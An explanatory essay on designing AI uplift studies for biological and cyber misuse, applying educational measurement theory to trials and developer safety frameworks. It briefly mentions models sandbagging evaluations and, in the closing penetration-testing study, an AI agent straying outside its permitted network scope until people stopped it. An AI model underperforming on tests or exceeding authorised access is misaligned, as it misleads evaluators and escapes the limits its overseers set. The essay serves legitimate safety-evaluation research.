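# What educational measurement teaches about designing AI uplift studies for dangerous capabilities

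## Uplift studies and the measurement problem they share with education

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers recruit participants, give only some of them the system, set everyone the same task and compare the scores. The difference between the two groups' scores is the uplift. Researchers have used the method on programming, legal work and customer service, where they hope AI makes people more productive. AI developers and governments also use it to study whether an AI system could make it easier for someone to produce a biological or chemical weapon or to break into a computer network. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is a little misleading, because some of these studies find that access to AI does not improve performance.

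Researchers assign access to the AI at random because people who choose to use it may be keener or more skilled to begin with, so higher scores among them would not show that the AI helped. Random assignment spreads these differences fairly evenly across the two groups when the groups are large, and less dependably when they are small. If the gap in scores is then too big to be explained by luck, the AI very probably caused it. Medical researchers developed this design, the randomised controlled trial, to test treatments. The people with access to the AI form the treatment group, and those without it form the control group. The control condition is the set of tools and help that the researchers allow the control group, usually including at least a search engine.

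Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a typical trial in 2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, gives the details. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the treatment group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide. With groups that small, one or two unusually able participants can change the average a lot. OpenAI had published a larger trial in January 2024, in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on planning a biological threat, some with only the internet and others also with a research version of its GPT-4 model.

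The participants wrote plans, but nobody carried them out. Every study of a dangerous capability needs some stand-in for the real act, although a trial by the research organisation Active Site came closer to the practical side by having novices work in a real laboratory.

### Why testing the AI by itself does not settle the question

Testing a model without human participants is much cheaper. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a developer can run a new model through one in hours. Benchmark results fill most of the safety documents that developers publish. They measure what the model knows, which is only part of what a would-be attacker needs.

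In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic reported that the model scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, on which experts average 0.221. But the company also wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help a person with basic technical training produce a known type of weapon. Part of the reason is that the model's usefulness depends on the user. Testers found that it gave optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the errors, while people who did not carried them forward. The same model can therefore help different users by different amounts, which a score for the model alone cannot measure.

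Other common methods involve people, but in the wrong role. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers hire raters to judge a model's answers; Google, for instance, once had specialists assess a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions. These raters read the output but never try to use it. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful material out of a model and usually stop once it appears. They seldom check what the same people could have done with a search engine.

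Benchmarks can still be useful. A bad score may be more informative than a good one, since a model that can't answer virology questions can hardly teach virology. This inference fails if the model is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

### How uplift evidence enters release decisions

The largest developers publish frameworks that name the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and they define the misuse thresholds largely in terms of help to people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) sets its lower chemical and biological threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1, April 17) includes levels for "CBRN uplift" (chemical, biological, radiological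 and nuclear weapons) and "Cyber uplift", and specifies that uplift means additional harm relative to a baseline without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability as one of three areas. Its High threshold, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021.

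Developers set conditions for models that reach these levels. At Google, a governance body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release, and at the critical levels the body needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic commits to filtering the model's inputs and outputs, controlling who may bypass the filters, and protecting the model from theft.

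Uplift trials are one of several inputs a company uses to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, alongside automated tests, expert red-teaming and outside assessments. Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide the matter. Thresholds can also change. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and in the May update Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic listed two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it says it may omit such trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the verdict.

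AI companies have made several important decisions without a clear finding of uplift. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out uplift at the level of concern and released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while stating in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices. Anthropic took the same conservative approach to Mythos 5.1 at its lower threshold.

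A company that is willing to apply the safeguards anyway has little need for a precise estimate. The evidence matters more when a company wants to conclude that a model falls short of a threshold, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons. The expert panels' "uplift" figures in the Mythos 5.1 system card are the experts' own ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, made without a control group. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the conclusion but objected that it relied on subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts.

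### What educational measurement has to offer

Schools, universities and licensing bodies have long had to judge what people can do from a short performance under artificial conditions. The theory developed for this work uses terms that fit uplift studies well, and the example of a driving test is enough to introduce them.

The construct is the ability a test is meant to measure, which for a driving test is safe driving without supervision. An examiner can't observe that ability directly, so they watch a learner for part of an hour and count faults, and the count is the score. Reliability is how consistent the result would be with another examiner, route or day. Validity concerns what the score means and whether it supports the decision to grant a licence. A machine-marked quiz on road signs could be highly reliable and still be a poor basis for that decision.

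A test's validity can fail in two ways. A driving test that never includes darkness or heavy rain leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which specialists call construct underrepresentation. If a competent driver fails because of nerves, or a weak one passes by memorising the route, scores differ for reasons unrelated to driving ability, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. To defend a test, its designers set out a validity argument, a chain of inferences from the faults on the day, to driving in general, to the decision to grant a licence, with separate evidence needed for each inference.

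Anthropic's 2025 trial relies on the same chain of inferences, from Deloitte's marks to the quality of the plans, from that quality to what the participants could do in a real attempt, and from there to a decision about safeguards. Good evidence for one inference doesn't support the next. Reliability is also a problem. Two of the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

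*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI evaluation in general has neglected the lessons of educational measurement. It cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, about 22% of which were published without a definition of what they measured. It also reports that when researchers applied standard diagnostics from testing to GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, they found about 8.8% of the items faulty. Removing those items moved one model from ninth place to second among eleven. The paper explicitly leaves safety evaluation out of its scheme, because what counts as a correct response there depends on context and values. That reservation applies less to an uplift study, where people either complete a task or fail to, though somebody must still decide which task is worrying enough to study.

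Whoever designs a driving test or an uplift study has to answer four questions.

- What should the test measure? An examiner decides whether parking counts. An uplift researcher decides whether a written plan counts, or only practical work.
- What help may people have? A reversing camera changes a parking test, and a calculator changes a mathematics exam. Training in how to use the AI, or a version of it without safeguards, changes an uplift study.
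- What is the right comparison? A learner's score has a pass mark next to it. An uplift result has the performance of people without the AI, which is hard to pin down now that ordinary software contains so much of it.
- How can the test resist gaming? Learners memorise routes, and control participants can open a forbidden chatbot on a phone.

### What practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the American research organisation RAND, give the fullest account of how these questions arise in practice, based on interviews they held in July and August 2025. They approached 53 people with experience of uplift studies on language models, and 16 agreed to be interviewed. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which nine were public, four were under review and three will probably stay unpublished. Fifteen of the studies were randomised, six dealt mainly with biology, and seven looked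 in some way at worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 people, with a median of 110.

The team identified nine challenges from the transcripts and sorted them by the kind of validity they threaten, using a scheme from experimental social science. Construct validity, in nearly the sense above, is whether the study's tasks, tools and groups correspond to what they are supposed to represent. Internal validity is whether the AI caused the difference within the study, and external validity is whether the effect would hold for other people and settings. The team also judged how far older trials had met each problem.

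| Challenge | What goes wrong | Validity at risk | Precedent in older trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A study covers one route to harm and leaves others untested | Construct | Yes, and the usual remedies mostly work |
| Control conditions | Everyday tools already contain AI, so "without AI" has no obvious meaning | Construct | Yes, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Recruitment | Attackers do not volunteer, and specialists are expensive | External | Yes, and the usual remedies mostly work |
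| AI literacy | Participants differ in their skill with AI, and the skill grows over time | Internal, external | Yes, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Intervention fidelity | The provider changes the model during the study | Construct, internal | Weak or none |
| Interference | Control participants use AI anyway, or pick up its advice from others | Internal | Yes, but the usual remedies fall short |
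| Expectancy | Participants know they have the AI, and their beliefs about it affect how they work | Internal, external | Yes, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Documentation | Commercial or security secrecy keeps the methods out of print | External | Yes, and the usual remedies mostly work |
| Interpretation | A result for one model at one moment has to inform decisions about later ones | External | Yes, and the usual remedies mostly work |

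So eight of the nine problems have a precedent, and only the model that changes mid-study is really new. Paskov and colleagues write that fields with deep experience of such trials remain "severely underleveraged" in uplift research, and they name medicine, psychology and economics. They don't name education, but the theory of testing belongs to psychology as much as to education. That theory is strongest on the construct, an idea that Paskov and colleagues note economists have largely stopped using when they discuss validity.

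The sample is narrow. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company, so the study reveals little about the practices of developers, who run many of the studies that bear on release. The novelty ratings are the team's own judgement. The list of problems is still credible, since later interviews turned up few new ones.

### Where the comparison with education breaks down

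A driving licence authority can check its test by following the people who passed and seeing whether those with fewer faults have fewer crashes. Nobody can check an uplift study this way, because letting participants carry out a plan would be indefensible and real attacks are too rare to supply the missing data. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar ones. That would strengthen the middle of the validity argument, but the last step, from the nearest safe task to the dangerous act, would still rest on expert judgement.

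Incentives also differ between exams and uplift studies. A learner driver wants a high score, and much of exam security exists to stop people from looking better than they are. A company that builds an AI system may prefer a low uplift result, because high uplift can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release, and that company often designs and pays for the study.

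## Defining the capability to be measured

"Help with making a biological weapon" could mean answering questions about viruses, drafting a plan, keeping cells alive in a dish or running a laboratory for months. An AI system might help a lot with one of these and very little with another. Researchers therefore have to decide which ability to measure before they choose a task, and their choice limits what they can conclude.

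In an influential paper, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so the same exam can support one conclusion well and another poorly. He thought every assessment faced two main threats to validity. The test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation, and its scores may be affected by things it is not meant to measure, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

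Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. If a history test uses difficult reading passages, poor readers will score lower than their knowledge of history deserves. Pupils who already know a passage in a reading test will score too high. A study that marks written plans is open to both errors. A control participant who understands the work but writes poor English may lose marks, and a treatment participant whose plan would fail in practice may gain marks because an AI system made it fluent and well organised. Both errors inflate the measured uplift, because only the treatment group has the AI system's help with writing.

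Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers wanted to assess. Similarly, skill in questioning a chatbot is relevant to a study of what today's novices can do with an AI system, but it distorts the results of a study of the most the system could offer anyone.

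### Working backwards from the claim

In evidence-centred design, a method from educational testing, designers choose the task last. As Mislevy and Riconscente (2005) describe it in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, designers first write down the claim they want to make about people. They then ask what people with the ability would do or produce that others would not, and finally design a task that gives people the opportunity to do it. Designers who instead start with a task that is easy to run have to work out later what it measures. Zieky, of the Educational Testing Service, calls the method a family of practices and not a rigid procedure.

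The reasoning resembles a court case. In Mislevy and Riconscente's example, a witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after a red car was stolen. The sighting supports the charge, but a friend may have lent her a different red car that day. A careful prosecutor looks for evidence against that alternative, and a careful test designer does the same for every other explanation of a high or low score. Designers also separate the focal ability, which the claim is about, from additional abilities that the task requires. For each additional ability, they decide whether to assume that everyone has it, measure it too, or change the task so that nobody needs it.

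Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI system would let people without laboratory training do the practical work of building a virus. The claim might be that novices with the system can do this work unaided and that comparable novices with only the internet cannot. A written answer is weak evidence for this claim, because people can describe procedures that they can't perform. A physical product that meets a standard fixed in advance is much better evidence. The task needs a real laboratory, a harmless goal and no instructions, since instructions would supply the help that the study is trying to measure. It also requires other abilities, such as working safely, basic chatbot use and attending for weeks. The designers can teach everyone safety and basic chatbot use beforehand, and pay people to attend.

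Active Site's summer 2025 trial fits this description closely, although its designers did not use the vocabulary of evidence-centred design.

### A trial with real laboratory work

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. They worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the treatment group, which had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

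The study used five tasks, all with harmless materials. Cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production formed the core series, which models the path from a genetic sequence to a virus. Accurate pipetting came first as a warm-up, and measuring a quantity of RNA was an extra task. Participants received a goal for each task but no method. They picked materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items and could try as often as they liked. Two coordinators with no part in the assessment collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two groups together, so the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

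The primary outcome, which the team registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Treatment group (AI and internet) | Control group (internet only) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The percentages for the core sequence represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few finishers, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on this outcome. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though cell culture came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and was significant. The treatment group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

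Hong and colleagues divided all the tasks except pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Using a post hoc statistical model of all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, and nearly as consistent with no benefit. They make a very large benefit unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times.

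### From the scores to a judgement about risk

Test designers had long had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence of validity, but much less on which evidence to collect. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) proposed using the validity argument to set priorities, with most effort going into its doubtful inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications), which become four premises in an uplift study.

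- **Scoring:** the scores reflect how well the participants performed.
- **Generalisation:** the participants would perform about as well on similar tasks.
- **Extrapolation:** the tasks stand for the dangerous capability.
- **Implications:** the capability makes real harm more likely, by enough to matter for the decision.

Scores are easiest to challenge when markers judge written work, because they may reward good prose. Researchers can train the markers, hide which group each plan came from and check that the markers agree. They could also have an editor bring all the plans to the same standard of English before marking. The laboratory trial largely avoided the problem, because instruments measured most of the products. However, after the study the team cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach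 it. The team made this change before learning who had been in which group, which protects well against bias.

Partial progress is harder to score. A pass-or-fail score gives the same zero to someone who failed at the last step and someone who never started. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually, but in molecular cloning the treatment group was ahead at every step except the final one, where it fell behind. Counting completed steps can therefore show where AI helps, but it is a poor substitute for counting finished products.

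Generalisation is doubtful because AI's usefulness varied so much from task to task. In the chat records, participants got workable instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A trial with more tasks like cell culture would probably have found more uplift, and one with more tasks like cloning would have found less. Messick described a conflict between depth and breadth, since a long, realistic task leaves little time for others. The estimate of 1.4 explicitly generalises, because the statistical model behind it predicts performance on a task that nobody ran. That model treats the five tasks as a sample from a larger pool, but the team chose them for their roles in one workflow. Results from new tasks and new participants would support that assumption better than any further analysis of the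 same five.

Extrapolation is the weakest of the four inferences here, and probably in any study of a dangerous capability, because the safe version of the work may leave out whatever makes the real version hard. Hong and colleagues disclose what they omitted.

- **Acquiring materials.** Participants found everything they needed in stock. The trial provides no evidence on whether novices could obtain the materials themselves, or whether AI would help them do it.
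- **Setting up a laboratory.** Participants walked into a fully equipped one, with safety officers on hand. Someone working alone would have to choose, buy and maintain equipment, and AI might be more useful for that than for handling cells, or less.
- **Joining the steps.** Staff supplied the DNA for virus production, so nobody had to rely on what they had made themselves. The team kept the tasks biologically separate for safety. In a connected project an early fault can ruin later work, and the trial did not test whether AI would help novices to notice one.

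The cloning task was also simpler than real cloning, and Active Site notes that its stand-in virus is generally considered easier to build than at least one virus that causes disease. All of this makes the success rates too high as estimates of what novices could achieve from start to finish, but it could make the measured uplift either too high or too low. Suppose that half of the people with AI complete the laboratory work and a quarter of those without it do, a gap of 25 percentage points. If only one person in ten could obtain the materials, with or without AI, the overall success rates would be 5% and 2.5%. The gap would shrink to 2.5 points, although AI would still double the chance of success. If AI also doubled the chance of obtaining the materials, the rates would be 10% and 2.5%, and AI would quadruple the chance of success. A trial that provides the materials can't distinguish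 these cases.

Some of this can be tested. A harmless project that starts with an empty room and ends with a finished product would cover most of the omissions, at much greater expense. Messick recommended comparing novices with experts, and a version of that could be done cheaply. If people who do such work for a living can't pass the tasks, the tasks are measuring something else. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed asking specialists and decision-makers, before a study starts, how well its tasks represent the real work. Asking beforehand is important because people who dislike a result can easily find reasons to call the task unrealistic.

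The remaining premise concerns what the result implies for real risk. Better laboratory skills among novices may change the danger very little if almost none of them want to cause harm, or if the serious threat comes from trained people. A member of the trial team, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, acknowledged that the trial directly addressed only one threat model (an account of who might attack and how), in which a novice attempts laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Evidence for this premise has to come from outside the experiment, such as from studies of who has attempted such attacks and what stopped them. Recording people's expectations in advance also helps. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) had forecast that 27% of the treatment group and 12% of the control group would complete the core sequence. The METR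 post reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result. That seems reasonable for novices using those models but would not be for trained biologists, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

Some specialists would leave implications out of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), argues that supporting what a score means and supporting how people use it are separate tasks that need different methods. This distinction is useful in uplift studies. A research team can defend a result of 5.2% versus 6.6% as accurate for its participants, but whether a company should release a model based on that result depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, which no trial measures.

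### Knowing, planning and doing

In 1990 the American medical educator George Miller arranged the assessment of doctors as a pyramid. The base covers whether a student knows the facts. The second level covers whether the student knows how to use them, for example by choosing a treatment for a patient described on paper. At the third level, the student shows how to do the work by examining an actor playing a patient while an assessor watches. The top level covers what the doctor does in daily practice.

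Evidence about uplift can be sorted into the same levels. Benchmarks test knowledge, but the model's rather than a person's. The written plans that Deloitte graded for Anthropic belong to the level of knowing how. The laboratory trial reached the level of showing how, which is the highest an acceptable study can reach.

Strong evidence at one level can be a poor predictor of results at the next. Hong and colleagues selected their models for high scores on biology benchmarks, including some on which AI already outperformed experts, but access to the models did not measurably change how many novices finished the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The team's explanation is that watching someone work conveys things that text does not, such as how healthy cells look.

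Miller's pyramid fits people using AI less well in one respect, because it places skill on top of understanding. That was natural for the people Miller was assessing, who relied on their own knowledge. Someone with an AI system can follow instructions correctly without understanding them, and so might reach "shows how" without reaching "knows how". A novice's poor score on a written test would therefore be weak evidence that they would fail in the laboratory with AI help.

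*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that set out to test practical skill separately from knowledge. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The task took three days, and everyone had two attempts. Five people had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet, and five had the internet alone. Four of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with three of the five without it. But the team had defined success as detecting the protein in the final sample, and one person in each group completed every stage without producing a detectable amount, so three people with ChatGPT and two without it succeeded.

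A difference of one person between groups of five is no evidence of uplift in either direction. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, sometimes helping them write a better prompt, so the scores partly reflect the experts' skill. Messick's term for this is irrelevant easiness. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the help makes it hard to know how difficult the task was.

The pilot is more valuable for what the observers saw. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A written test of laboratory knowledge would probably miss that mistake, because it arises when someone is working at a particular machine. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed the volunteers down.

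The team used this experience to draw up requirements for a good task. It should be safe, so hard that few or no control participants can finish it, and representative of the threat. Researchers should also be able to score it objectively and divide it into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. These aims conflict. A task that is too hard for the control group may also be too hard for the treatment group, which is roughly what happened with the core sequence in the larger trial. Separate segments show where AI helps, but not whether anyone could combine them. One compromise would be to let participants use their own product in the next segment if it works, give them a replacement if it doesn't, and record which they used.

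### Routes that nobody tested

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers have to restrict the routes to harm artificially to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. For example, an expert in biology might see no uplift in one kind of laboratory work while the same model made another kind much easier. The same applies to computer attacks, where an interviewee worried about whether the practice networks in a study resembled real ones.

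A single sound trial can show that AI helps with at least one route, but showing that it helps with none would require a trial of every route, or a good argument that the untested ones are no more promising. Suppose four routes each have a 1% chance of success without AI, and a model raises one of them to 10% without changing the other three. Trials of those three would find no benefit, yet an attacker who chose the improved route would be ten times as likely to succeed. A positive finding for one route also doesn't establish that AI improves an attacker's best chance of success. If a fifth route already offered a 20% chance without AI, the model's help would add nothing for an attacker who knew about that route.

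Researchers cannot test every route. According to the METR post, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and studies of expert teams working on novel weapons would be considerably harder to run. Researchers can learn more from each trial by choosing skills that many routes share (cell culture is probably one), or by asking specialists where AI is most likely to help and starting there.

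According to the post, the result is also evidence about many other threats, because models' benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together across subjects. This is a weak argument for ruling out uplift elsewhere. The scores measure what models know, and the trial showed that this can be only loosely related to what people achieve with them. Even within one laboratory, the same models looked more useful for cell culture than for cloning.

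Educational tests usually cover a domain by sampling from it. Messick wanted tasks that represent all the important parts of the domain, which examiners can identify by studying a curriculum or a job. A student who answers well on a fair sample of the syllabus probably knows most of it. Attacks have no syllabus, and average uplift is a misleading measure because an attacker can choose the route and needs only one that works. A model could give almost no help on nineteen routes out of twenty, and so have a low average uplift, but still be dangerous because of the help it gives on the twentieth.

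## Whose ability is measured: the person, the tool or the two together

A treatment-group score in an uplift study measures the combined performance of a person and an AI system. If novices with a chatbot answer 40% of a set of virology questions correctly, they may have learned some virology, copied the chatbot's answers, or replaced good answers with worse ones of their own. Each explanation would have different implications for risk, even though the score is the same.

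Education researchers met this problem when computers arrived in classrooms. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while someone works in partnership with it, from effects *of* the technology, which persist when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist may play more rhythmically while it ticks, and may or may not still do so once it stops.

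Salomon and colleagues asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the "joint system" of person and machine. They offered a view for each answer, one emphasising what the pair can do and the other what the learner retains afterwards. Schools usually care most about what the learner retains, while risk assessors usually care more about what the pair can do, because an attacker can use the AI from start to finish.

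### Mathematics tests with and without calculators

Calculators forced examiners to choose between measuring the person alone and measuring the person with the tool. In *The Use of Calculators on the ASVAB* (2018), the Office of People Analytics defends the ban on calculators in the US military's entrance test with the example of a question that asks for the square root of 27/3. Without a calculator, a candidate has to divide 27 by 3 and then know the square root of 9. With one, the candidate can just type in the expression, so a correct answer shows little about the candidate's arithmetic. The office wants to measure unaided skill because some military jobs still require calculations by hand in the field.

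In experiments, the effect of calculators varied greatly from question to question. Morgan and Stevens (1991), in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations*, tested nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 American high schools. One section had 40 questions that could be solved without a calculator, and about half the students were allowed to use one. Calculators substantially improved performance on only three questions. The section was also more reliable for students without calculators, so it measured the two groups slightly differently.

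Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 70 questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, to students from 275 high schools and let a random half use calculators. Calculators helped on some questions and hurt on others. They could also make a question a better or worse measure of mathematical reasoning. Presumably they make it worse when the difficulty lies in the arithmetic, and better when arithmetic mistakes would otherwise hide good reasoning. Bridgeman and colleagues also found that students who routinely used calculators in classroom tests had a relative advantage, so the scores partly reflected familiarity with the tool.

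Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, identified SAT questions that become inappropriate once calculators are allowed, because the questions then measure quite different skills. Uplift researchers who borrow questions from biology benchmarks run the same risk, because a question that tests a novice's ability to research and reason without AI may only test whether the novice pastes it into a chatbot when one is available.

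The comparison with calculators has an important limit. If the military ever allowed calculators, the Office of People Analytics would rescale the test to remove any average gain and keep new scores comparable with old ones. That adjustment suits a test meant to compare people, but it would erase the result of an uplift study, which measures how much the tool adds.

### When the tool is taken away

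*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) measured both kinds of effect in one trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics in class and then sat an exam without any help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. A second group also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints and held back the answers.

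Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without one, and 127% higher with the tutoring version. Pupils then took an exam without a chatbot. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, which had never had one, probably because many of them had asked it for answers and so practised less themselves. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the control group.

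Lasting effects matter for misuse when an attacker can lose access to the AI, for instance because a developer closes an account, withdraws a model or adds a new filter. An attacker who was only following instructions may then get stuck at the next step, while one who has learned the skill keeps it. If the school result carried over, cutting off a dependent user would be a more effective safeguard than an ordinary uplift figure suggests. It may well not carry over, because teenagers preparing for an exam are a poor guide to determined adults. Developers also can't withdraw a model that an attacker has already downloaded. Researchers could learn more about lasting effects by removing the AI for the last part of a trial and having both groups do one more task.

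### Novices, experts and AI models on the same questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using AI, novices without it, experts without it, and AI models working alone. The eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer, ranged from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to programming exercises of up to five hours and a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours.

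Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology worked through the question sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. Each person served as their own comparison, which is especially important in so small a group. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer exercises, usually one each, either with AI or without. Participants working with AI could use several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

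AI raised the novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (an odds ratio of 4.16). The average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on a test of virology troubleshooting, from 0.104 to 0.413 on questions about working with human pathogens, and from 0.167 to 0.778 on one programming exercise. The only task set without a gain was the virology design exercise, where the average score was 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper.

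The assisted novices also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Experts averaged 0.222 on the virology test and 0.310 on the pathogen questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could take up to an hour and a half, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices.

On most of the sets with suitable data, the best AI model did better alone than the novices did with AI.

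| Task set | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Working with human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average model), 0.211 (best model) |

On the molecular biology questions, assisted novices scored about half as much as AI alone. Someone who submitted a good model's answers unchanged would have beaten most of them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Yet 83% of the assisted participants checked its output at least once, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. Novices who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may discard the right one when they check.

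The gap is probably a little smaller in practice than in the table, because nobody tells a novice in advance which model will score best. People clearly improved on the AI only on Humanity's Last Exam, and that advantage may have come more from web searches than from the novices' judgement. The models answered from a single prompt, whereas participants had the internet and up to four hours. A few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

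### A study in which people made the difference

Penetration testers break into a client's network with permission, to find weaknesses the client can fix. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired 40 people, mainly by their experience of this work, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice network. The agent was the coding tool Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers also ran the agent once with nobody directing it.

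Participants earned one to eight points for each weakness they demonstrated, depending on its severity. The researchers also recorded whether participants got past the internet-facing outer zone and found a weakness on an internal system.

| Outcome | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached internal systems | 15% | 65% | No |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
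| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |

The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, much as in the biology study. But it earned all its points in the outer zone, where all 40 participants also gained a foothold. People with AI got much deeper into the systems than people alone, while the agent alone never got past the outer zone. Depth is probably the better measure of danger, because an intruder usually wants what is on the internal systems. Researchers who had recorded only the scores would have concluded that the people were making the AI less effective.

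Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 times when a participant intervened in the agent's work. In nearly half of these, the person told it what to do next. The largest share of interventions (31%) came after an initial break-in, when someone had to decide which new systems to pursue. In about a fifth of all interventions, the person restricted or stopped the agent, which tended to stray outside the part of the network that participants had permission to attack. A criminal would not have to respect those limits, so the same people might have achieved even more with the same agent in a real attack.

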